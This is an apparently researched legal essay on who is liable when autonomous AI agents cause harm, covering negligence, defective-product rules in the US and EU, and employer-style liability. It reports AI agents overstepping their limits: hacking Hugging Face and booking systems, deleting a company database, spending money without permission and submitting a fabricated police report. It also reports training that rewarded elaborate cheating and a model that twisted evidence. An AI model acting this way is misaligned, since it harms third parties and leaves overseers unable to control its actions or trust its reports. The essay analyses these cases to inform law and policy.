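But courts would need to know the probabilities. The closest evidence so far is Anthropic's rerun of the malicious-package incident with several of its models. Those results are useful for judging the developer's choices, but to judge the deployer, a court would need an experiment that changed the agent's permissions.

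### The user

The wholesaler has no obligation to spend $5,000 on a check that prevents $1,000 of expected loss. The check is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the $2 million loss by more than 0.25 percentage points, because 0.25% of $2 million is $5,000. It might do that if the wholesaler had caught the agent breaking into another warehouse a month earlier. A user's duty therefore depends heavily on what the user knows.

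Herbosch similarly thinks users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make informed decisions about an AI system. This gives developers a reason to warn users. If the developer warns that the agent has tried to bypass booking systems when it can't get a slot, the wholesaler knows what to check. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't give the wholesaler that information, and it would be strange if it let the developer pass the loss to the user.

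Tesla blamed the user for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, arguing that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury held Tesla liable but put about two thirds of the fault on the driver, so Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* is only partly right to describe the jury as unconvinced. A driver can at least see the road, but the wholesaler would have to notice, probably within seconds, that its agent was inside somebody else's software.

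Sometimes the user is also the victim. PocketOS, whose database a coding agent deleted, had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. If a company in that position sued in England, the court could apply the rule of contributory negligence and reduce its damages to reflect its share of the fault. The UKJT sees no reason why the rule can't apply to AI, especially in commercial use, and gives the example of a user who fails to step in when errors first appear. The rule can reduce damages but not eliminate them, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

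### Could everyone call the harm unforeseeable?

A careless defendant usually pays only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have anticipated. After the refrigeration fails, the wholesaler might say it had never heard of an agent hacking a warehouse. The deployer might say it relied on a model from a reputable company. The developer might say it had no idea anyone was using its model to book deliveries. If a court accepts all three defenses, the owners of the food recover nothing, even though two of the three companies skipped precautions that were plainly worth taking.

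Choi doesn't think this argument should help a developer much. The precise way an injury happens doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable. And a developer that can't predict what its system will do has probably been careless in releasing a volatile system without proper controls. He also doubts that the AI is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim.

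Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. "An agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its task" is clearly foreseeable after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, and the spoiled food would fit that description. "An agent invents an eyewitness account and sends it to the police" is much harder to foresee, but the same act is easier to foresee when described as "an agent submits false information through a web form". Choi's principle supports using the broader descriptions, but it doesn't specify how broad they should be.

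Rane argues that people can't reliably predict how AI systems will behave, because the systems' mistakes often look nothing like human mistakes. Developers could predict much more if they put in the time, but they currently have little incentive to do so. Negligence law can weaken that incentive further, because a developer that tests for a tendency to hack and finds one has created evidence for a future claimant. The law partly addresses this by judging defendants on what they should have known as well as what they knew. But a court then has to decide what proper testing would have found, which is difficult if nobody did the testing. Rane would therefore have regulators require tests before consumers come into contact with a system, and publication of the results. Courts could then judge each party by how responsibly it acted on its knowledge of the system's tendencies.

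The UKJT's view is fairly favourable to victims. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The answer would depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody was supervising it or should have been.

But the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to use its power to prevent the misuse when it should have. The more general-purpose the AI is, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also said that any particular use of a foundation model may be hard to foresee because the model has so many possible uses.

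Today's leading agents are highly autonomous and highly general, so these parts of the statement seem to conflict. They are easier to reconcile if courts ask whether the developer could foresee the agent's behaviour, rather than the customer's use of it. A developer may have no reason to think about warehouses, but if it knows, or should know, that its model tends to hack when it gets stuck, it can expect the model to do so wherever it is used.

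California's AB 316 bars the argument that the AI caused the harm by itself, but it probably changes less than that suggests. Choi already considered the argument weak, and Penningtons Law, in *AI liability enters the real world*, expects English judges to find it unpersuasive even without such a law. AB 316 also doesn't define careful training, so a developer can presumably still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Courts may have trouble barring the argument that the agent acted by itself while allowing the argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do, because the two are similar.

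### Is fault-based law enough?

Negligence has some advantages over the alternatives. It can apply to everyone in the chain, and it requires each of them to take whatever precautions are worth their cost. In the warehouse example, it leads to the cheapest combination if courts apply it perfectly. It also needs no new legislation. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UKJT's conclusion that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime.

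Choi also argues that a negligence claim makes courts examine what people did when they designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system. In his view, regulations based on a model's technical features, and comparisons of AI to children or wild animals, let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause others. The OpenAI case supports him, since the most damaging facts are about decisions by staff.

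Judges may also be reluctant to impose strict liability, as Ryan Calo expects. Choi observes that courts have tended to move away from strict liability towards rules based on reasonableness, partly because people see those rules as fairer. If both are right, most victims will have to rely on negligence for now.

The first argument against relying on negligence law is that a jury can't easily find that a developer fell short when there is no written standard to apply. Choi himself notes that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have failed, with experts sharply divided and little evidence that any approach is safer than another. The US government acknowledges in its main framework for managing AI risk that there is little consensus on how to measure the broad principles it lists, such as safety and fairness.

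Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods, so Choi thinks they might come to agree on good practice. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that a level of care courts would accept today may seem careless once the industry settles on firmer standards, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Firmer standards would help future victims more than current ones.

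In the meantime, Choi suggests judging developers more like doctors, by the actual customs of their profession. Expert witnesses would have to explain those customs in court, and a court could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But this standard could be too lenient while the whole industry is making the same mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that their models hacked outside systems during testing, and each could point to the others as evidence of what was normal. Hand rejected that kind of defence in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though few tugboats carried them. A court applying the ordinary standard of reasonable care can also reject it when AI companies raise it.

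Negligence is also hard for a victim to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. The European Union considered but didn't adopt a rule that would have presumed a causal link once a victim had shown harm and fault. The rule would not have helped the victim prove fault, the element that depends most on how the developer trained the model.

Herbosch is often optimistic about existing law, but he writes that negligence law, unless changed, gives developers too little incentive to make AI safe. He prefers product liability for faults in training. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), covers only existing and foreseeable AI that performs "specific, targeted tasks". Agents that organise their own attacks on other companies fit that description only loosely, and he accepts that rapid progress may eventually require more fundamental reform.

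Negligence law works best against deployers that grant agents excessive permissions, users who ignore known risks, and developers that run dangerous tests carelessly. It is least reliable when the main cause of the harm was a training decision that looked reasonable at the time or that outsiders can't examine.

### What Washington wants to change

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, share this view, and President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, according to Eastland. On 9 October 2026 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but it didn't specify the consequences for companies that don't.

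This policy assumes that existing law gives victims a reliable claim. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that nobody yet knows whether the law requires AI companies to keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users are also responsible for the instructions they give. There are also few precedents on how careful companies have to be. Courts could fill these gaps over time, but only when somebody sues and the case doesn't settle.

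In September, AI executives signed a White House commitment that set out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment could still matter in court, because a company that skips a control it publicly agreed was sensible gives a claimant useful evidence that a reasonable developer would have used it.

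Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make the law more explicit. Hawley announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September, saying it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which requires a kind of intent that is hard to find when an agent acts by itself.

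*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill more fully. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

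On that description, the developer's standard is closer to ordinary negligence than to recklessness. A developer that skipped the $3,000 training fix could be liable because it should have known what its model could do. The wholesaler would be liable only if it knew the harm was coming. That difference makes sense for harm that starts in training, because the developer is much better placed to discover the model's tendency. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone harmed by a false police report.

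Reports from early October differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Another group of senators has been negotiating a broader bill that would give AI firms a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A national duty would make it harder for developers to argue that they owed nothing to distant strangers. But the September draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the final wording, those could include AB 316, which might let defendants in California blame the agent again.

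## When is an AI agent a defective product?

In a product liability claim, the court judges the product the developer sold and not, as in a negligence claim, the developer's conduct. That should help a victim who knows what the agent did but not how the company trained its model.

American law recognises three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute defined in 1998 in an influential summary called the Third Restatement. The booking agent that breaks into a warehouse's software and shuts down the refrigeration could have any of them:

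- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. If a storage fault corrupted one copy of the model, and only that copy hacked warehouses, the copy would have a manufacturing defect.
- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.
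- A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without them. A developer that knew its agent sometimes hacked when stuck, and told no customers, would probably have sold a product with this defect.

A manufacturing defect affects only the items that were made incorrectly, while design and warning defects affect every item sold, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* explains. A tendency learned in training is present in every copy of the model, so it looks like a design defect. Herbosch finds that lawyers usually classify harmful AI outputs this way.

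Warnings do little to protect third parties. According to Herbosch, a warning has to reach the people who use or oversee the agent, not everyone it might hurt. If the developer clearly warned the wholesaler, the warehouse can't claim that a warning was missing, even though it never saw one. The warning protects the warehouse only if the wholesaler acts on it, and people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

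### Two tests for a bad design

Most of the argument would therefore be about design. Some American courts use a cost-benefit test, some ask what consumers expect, and some consider both.

Under the cost-benefit test, the claimant has to identify an alternative design that was safer, affordable and practical. This test closely resembles the Hand formula. The training fix from the warehouse example is an obvious candidate. Herbosch also counts different training data, a better interface for human supervision and products that don't use AI. But an alternative may not be reasonable if it lacks the advantages that made the AI worth buying. For example, replacing the agent with an employee who uses a telephone would prevent the warehouse hack, but it wouldn't save the wholesaler any labour.

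The best evidence of a safer alternative may come from the developer's own experiments. A claimant suing over Mythos 5 could present Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 as the alternative design, since both behaved much better when Anthropic reran the malicious-package incident. If those models were less capable, Anthropic could reply that they were different products. A closer comparison is the copy of Mythos 5 that was given extra training exercises in respecting limits, after which it twisted evidence much less. But employees had preferred a version trained without early exercises of this kind, and the test for a defect takes a product's usefulness into account.

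Under the simpler consumer expectations test, the court asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect, so the claimant doesn't have to design a better one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine*, a lawsuit over ChatGPT, rely on this test.

The consumer expectations test is hard to apply to an AI agent's ordinary errors, because few consumers know how often a good diagnostic tool should miss a tumour. It works better for misconduct, since consumers surely don't expect a booking agent to break into a stranger's computer.

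Developers can lower consumers' expectations by publicising the risks, and news coverage could have the same effect. After the incidents of 2026, a developer might argue that everybody knows agents sometimes hack things. If a court agreed, a notorious agent would be less likely to count as defective than an unfamiliar one. The test also refers to consumers, but the warehouse never bought the agent.

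If a court uses only the cost-benefit test, suing over the product helps a victim less than the term "product liability" suggests. Herbosch notes that design-defect law generally isn't strict liability, because the court still decides what was reasonable.

### Could bad training be a manufacturing defect?

Herbosch's proposed solution is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable however careful they had been.

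Herbosch's argument depends on what the product is. If it includes the training process, then choosing the training data is part of the design. A court could instead define the product as the finished model, meaning the numbers and operations that turn an input into an output. Training data would then be more like a material used in a factory, such as steel, and bad data would be like bad material. He thinks the better definition may depend on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way.

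The proposal has the advantage of using an existing category. But to find a manufacturing defect, a court has to compare the product with its intended design, and nobody specifies everything a model will do. A court could treat the developer's published rules for its model's behaviour as the intended design. An agent that hacked the warehouse would then clearly be defective, but so would an agent that broke any other rule, and developers would have a reason to write vaguer rules.

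Poor data also wasn't the obvious problem in the best-documented incidents. OpenAI's training rewarded elaborate cheating, and Anthropic's left out some useful exercises. Herbosch suggests a broader version that covers inadequate training in general, which would fit both cases. A court would then have to decide how much training is adequate, which is much like asking what a reasonable developer would have done. It could avoid that question by treating any harmful tendency as proof of inadequate training, but the developer would then effectively be liable without any defect.

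Herbosch's other option is for courts to apply the alternative-design test more rigorously. Where people can already do the job, he would have courts consider whether the product should have used AI at all.

### The new European rules

The European Union uses a single definition for every kind of defect. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

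The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. EU law generally doesn't let a victim rely directly on a directive against a private company, so if a government misses the deadline, victims there would still have to sue under existing national law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

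The new rules cover only products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older agents. But if a company substantially changes an older agent through an update, it counts as a new product.

#### Who counts as the manufacturer?

Software is a product under the directive even when it runs in the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on another company's product is a manufacturer too. In the warehouse example, the company that trained the model made a component, and the company that sells the booking agent made the finished product. The wholesaler only uses the agent, so it isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent.

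Suppose a family rents a freezer locker at the warehouse, and the agent ruins the food inside. The family can claim the whole loss from the company that sells the agent, even if the defect is entirely in the model. It can also claim from the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can claim from its importer or authorised representative as well.

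This would solve the causation problem that arose when both companies were careless. In the negligence claim, the seller of the agent escaped liability because adding permission limits alone would have prevented only three in ten break-ins. In a product claim, the victim has to show that the defect caused the damage, whoever was responsible for the defect. If a safe agent would have had both the permission limits and the training fix, the probability of a break-in would have been 0.1% instead of 1%, so the defect accounts for nine in ten break-ins. That proportion matters because European courts often require more certainty than American ones.

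The model's developer isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished agent's design or the other company's instructions. OpenAI's models were far less dangerous with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so a developer could argue that its model was safe enough until a deployer removed those protections.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds a commercial agent on an exempt model, the business, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. Courts may have to decide whether a large company is acting commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers for its other services.

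#### What safety can people expect?

The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what any particular customer expected. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer gains little by warning that its agents sometimes hack. The directive's introduction says that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That passage guides courts but isn't a separate rule of liability, so the claimant still has to establish a defect.

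The law firm Freshfields expects the EU AI Act's requirements on robustness, cybersecurity and training data to influence what counts as defective. A court must also presume that a product was defective if it did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

A later, safer model doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Opus 5's better behaviour would help a claimant suing over Mythos 5, but the claimant would also need to explain why people were entitled to the same level of safety from Mythos 5.

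#### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

Most developers of leading models can update them at any time. Suppose a developer learns in June that its agents hack booking systems, does nothing, and the family loses its food in September. The developer can't defend itself by showing that the model looked safe at launch. It can be liable for the consequences of not issuing an update, even though the directive doesn't require it to issue one.

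#### How a victim can prove the case

The directive gives victims more help with evidence than ordinary negligence law does. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material. Freshfields warns AI companies that this could include source code, algorithms and training data. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant facing thousands of pages of agent logs.

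The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose the evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A claimant could argue that breaking into a warehouse to book a delivery is just as obviously a malfunction. The developer might answer that the agent was working properly but chose a bad way to finish its task.

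In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

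Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That helps people who don't immediately realise that an agent was involved. In most cases, the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market.

#### Could the developer say nobody could have known?

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if they have a good public-interest reason.

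The defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, and people can discover that an agent hacks even though developers still can't fully explain why models behave as they do. If the manufacturer still controls the software after launch, the defence also takes into account what could be discovered during that time. A developer would find it hard to use the defence for a tendency to hack that OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly reported.

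### Which victims get nothing?

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data even partly for work. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy aren't enough for a claim.

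The directive doesn't apply to the incidents of 2025 and 2026, but they are a useful test of its coverage:

| Incident | Loss | Would the directive cover this kind of loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family's freezer locker (hypothetical) | Spoiled private food | Yes |
| Businesses' food in the same warehouse (hypothetical) | $2 million of spoiled stock | No, it is business property |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Breached servers and copied code | No, the victim is a company |
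| PocketOS deletion | Deleted business database | No, the data were for business use |
| Australian fitness class | A lost booking | No, any loss was purely financial |
| Operator's grocery order | $31.43 spent without permission | No, the loss was purely financial |

Every real incident in the table falls outside the directive. Its rules on proof would have been very useful to Hugging Face or PocketOS, but neither company could have used them. Much of agents' work involves business data, accounts and money, so these exclusions will affect many of the people and companies that agents harm.

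The directive leaves other legal claims in place, so a business can still sue for negligence under national law. Another European proposal would have made that easier.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove fault-based claims under national law. The proposal included a presumption of causation, which the EU never adopted. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have helped companies as well as individuals.

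The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement. A parliamentary committee voted to keep working on the rules anyway (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the rules, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and warned of a patchwork of 27 national systems (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*).

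The proposed AI liability directive was formally withdrawn in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Two months later, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Victims who need to prove fault must now generally rely on national tort law, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

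A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found both instruments inadequate for high-risk AI. It recommended a dedicated strict liability regime instead, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. So reviving the old proposal wouldn't satisfy everyone who thinks the current law is too weak.

The argument returned in October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes how it split the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which we would hold the manufacturer liable.

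Her comparison is fair, but the new product rules already cover much of it. They will treat an agent that destroys a family's property much like the charger. The larger gap in coverage is for companies and for people who lose only money.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. But parts of the Act aren't in force yet, the package of changes that Kokalari steered through Parliament delayed a core part of it, and the Act's fines don't go to victims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, so at least one major developer is open to some new rules.

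### Do American courts treat AI as a product?

American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability law. The most important exception so far is a case about a chatbot.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming dependent on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that the app was not a product. The judge decided that it was one for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app" (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

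The judge let every claim continue except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage the court had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

*Garcia* may help an agent's victims more than a chatbot's. A chatbot's maker can argue that the claim is really about ideas, but a company would find it much harder to argue that about a break-in at a warehouse.

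The ruling also matters for developers whose models power other companies' products. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* discusses Garcia's claim that Google supplied a component. The judge pointed to Google's alleged involvement in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only sells access to a model would be less involved, so a claimant might have to show that the model itself was defective. That again raises the question of how to judge its training.

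Later cases haven't settled whether AI is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts extending to chatbots an approach they developed for social media, focusing on how the product works. Tech Policy Press' *From dolls to downloads courts reimagine product liability for the digital age* also finds that courts increasingly allow such claims to continue, though this doesn't decide whether the claimants should win.

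In February 2026 a California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite its title, the court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), doesn't establish that ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge refused on the procedural ground that the state cases wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

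OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Claimants can sometimes win without establishing that the technology is a product. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should recognise such features as products, which implies that state law on this point remains unsettled.

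### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. They could bring claims for defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

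Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system or dangerously misused it. If the seller of the booking agent retrained the model and made it more likely to hack, that would probably count as substantial modification. If a business gave an unmodified agent too much access, a court might find neither modification nor misuse, and the victim would have to sue for negligence.

The Act would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product. Deciding whether a design is defective would still be difficult, because courts would have to consider what the developer could reasonably have done differently. If the alleged defect is a tendency the model learned in training, the parties would need experts to argue about alternative training methods.

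### Harm before anyone sells the product

Herbosch observes that American product liability doesn't cover purely economic loss either. Spoiled food is property damage, so its owners could sue in the United States even if they were businesses. But a company that spends $500,000 investigating a break-in that caused no physical damage may have no product claim.

American law also judges a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did their damage in internal tests, and one of the models OpenAI was testing was never meant for release. A victim could argue that a released model had the same defect, but would struggle to hold a company liable as the seller of a model it hasn't sold.

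The European definition is somewhat broader. It includes companies that develop a product for their own use, and a product can count as in service without ever going on sale, provided it is used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. An AI company using its own agent for office work in Paris might qualify. A company testing an unreleased model on American servers probably wouldn't, even if the agent broke into a computer in Paris.

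Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which could close this gap. For now, someone harmed during a test would usually have to prove negligence. If an agent escaped from a carefully run test and harmed someone, that person might have no claim under either product liability or negligence.

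## Should a company answer for its agent as for an employee?

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. If a delivery driver runs a red light while working and hits a cyclist, the cyclist doesn't have to show that the company hired, trained or supervised the driver badly. A similar rule for AI agents would help people harmed by an agent that escaped from a carefully run test.

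According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently, "at least for now".

### When an employer has to pay

The victim has to establish three things:

- The person who did the harm was an employee. Courts look mainly at whether the company had the right to control how the person worked. A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides alone how to fix its pipes.
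- The employee committed a wrong, such as negligence or fraud. If the driver did nothing wrong and the cyclist swerved into the van, the employer owes nothing.
- The employee committed it within the scope of the job. Ramakrishnan cites the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

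*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) recounts Weil's nightclub example of the scope of employment. The club is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. An employee who breaks the employer's rules may still be acting within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who blocked a competitor's bus, although the company had forbidden its drivers to do so.

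*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) gives several reasons for making the employer pay. It is fair for a company that entrusts risky work to others to bear the resulting harm, and the company usually benefits from that work. It can also absorb or insure the loss more easily than the employee can. The prospect of paying also encourages it to choose, train and monitor its staff carefully.

These reasons apply at least as strongly to AI agents. A careless driver may lose his job and some of his savings, which gives him a reason to be careful. An agent has no savings, so the financial pressure has to fall on people and companies. Developers can also control an agent in ways no employer can control its staff, by retraining the model and rerunning its decisions thousands of times.

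In the warehouse example, under negligence law, the owners of the food bear the losses from accidents that happen despite the training fix and the permission limits. Suppose instead that one company could arrange both precautions and was liable for the agent as it would be for an employee. The company would pay for those losses, and it would still find both precautions worth paying for. The owners wouldn't have to prove that anyone had failed to take a precaution.

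### Nobody at OpenAI meant to hack anything

An AI agent isn't an agent in the traditional legal sense. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a legal agent must consent to act for someone else and under their control. Courts could probably overlook the missing consent, but the absence of a tort is harder to overlook. LawAI points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one because it has no legal duties.

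The problem is worse when the wrong requires a particular state of mind. Voss, a software developer and not a lawyer, reads the main US hacking law as requiring intentional access for every offence that might fit the Hugging Face attack, including those that cover careless damage. OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face on purpose, but the law doesn't treat a model as capable of intent, and none of OpenAI's staff intended the attack. Weil's warning that "no one could be liable" could then come true.

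*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the hacking law applies to a company whose agent acted autonomously. Ryan Calo thinks a criminal case would probably fail because it would require the company to have been at least reckless. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that he doubts courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human.

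Hacking law can apply to a company that intends its agent to log in to a site without the site's permission. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet shopping agent had been logging into customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The court thought Amazon would probably win under both federal and California hacking law. Perplexity had built Comet to log in, so the court didn't need to decide whether software can have intentions. According to Voss, an appeals court has since put the injunction on hold.

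A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is a harder test. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company wouldn't sue for now, but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. It wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

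California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents. But AB 316 only removes a defence, so the nonprofit still has to prove knowledge. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

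OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but that doesn't mean they knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

### How the law could supply the missing wrong

The simplest fix is to ask whether the act would have been wrong if a person had done it. LawAI calls this the fictive approach. A person who breaks into a gym's booking system to take someone else's place commits a wrong. If an agent did the same, a court would treat it as having committed a wrong too, and a company would pay.

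LawAI prefers to give agents actual legal duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such duties as part of a plan for agents that refuse to break the law. LawAI's main argument is that agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury would struggle to imagine a person doing the same. Lawmakers may also want rules that apply only to AI, which a human could never break.

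These are good reasons to prepare for the future, but the fictive approach would work for most of the incidents of 2026, because they involved things people also do, such as breaking into servers and lying to the police.

Courts would still need a way to deal with intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Tort law already does something similar with people. If someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain, a court treats them as having intended it.

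Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for examining what a defendant actually thought is to protect human freedom. For example, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors in online threat cases to prove something about the speaker's state of mind, partly because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. Current AI programs have no such freedom to protect.

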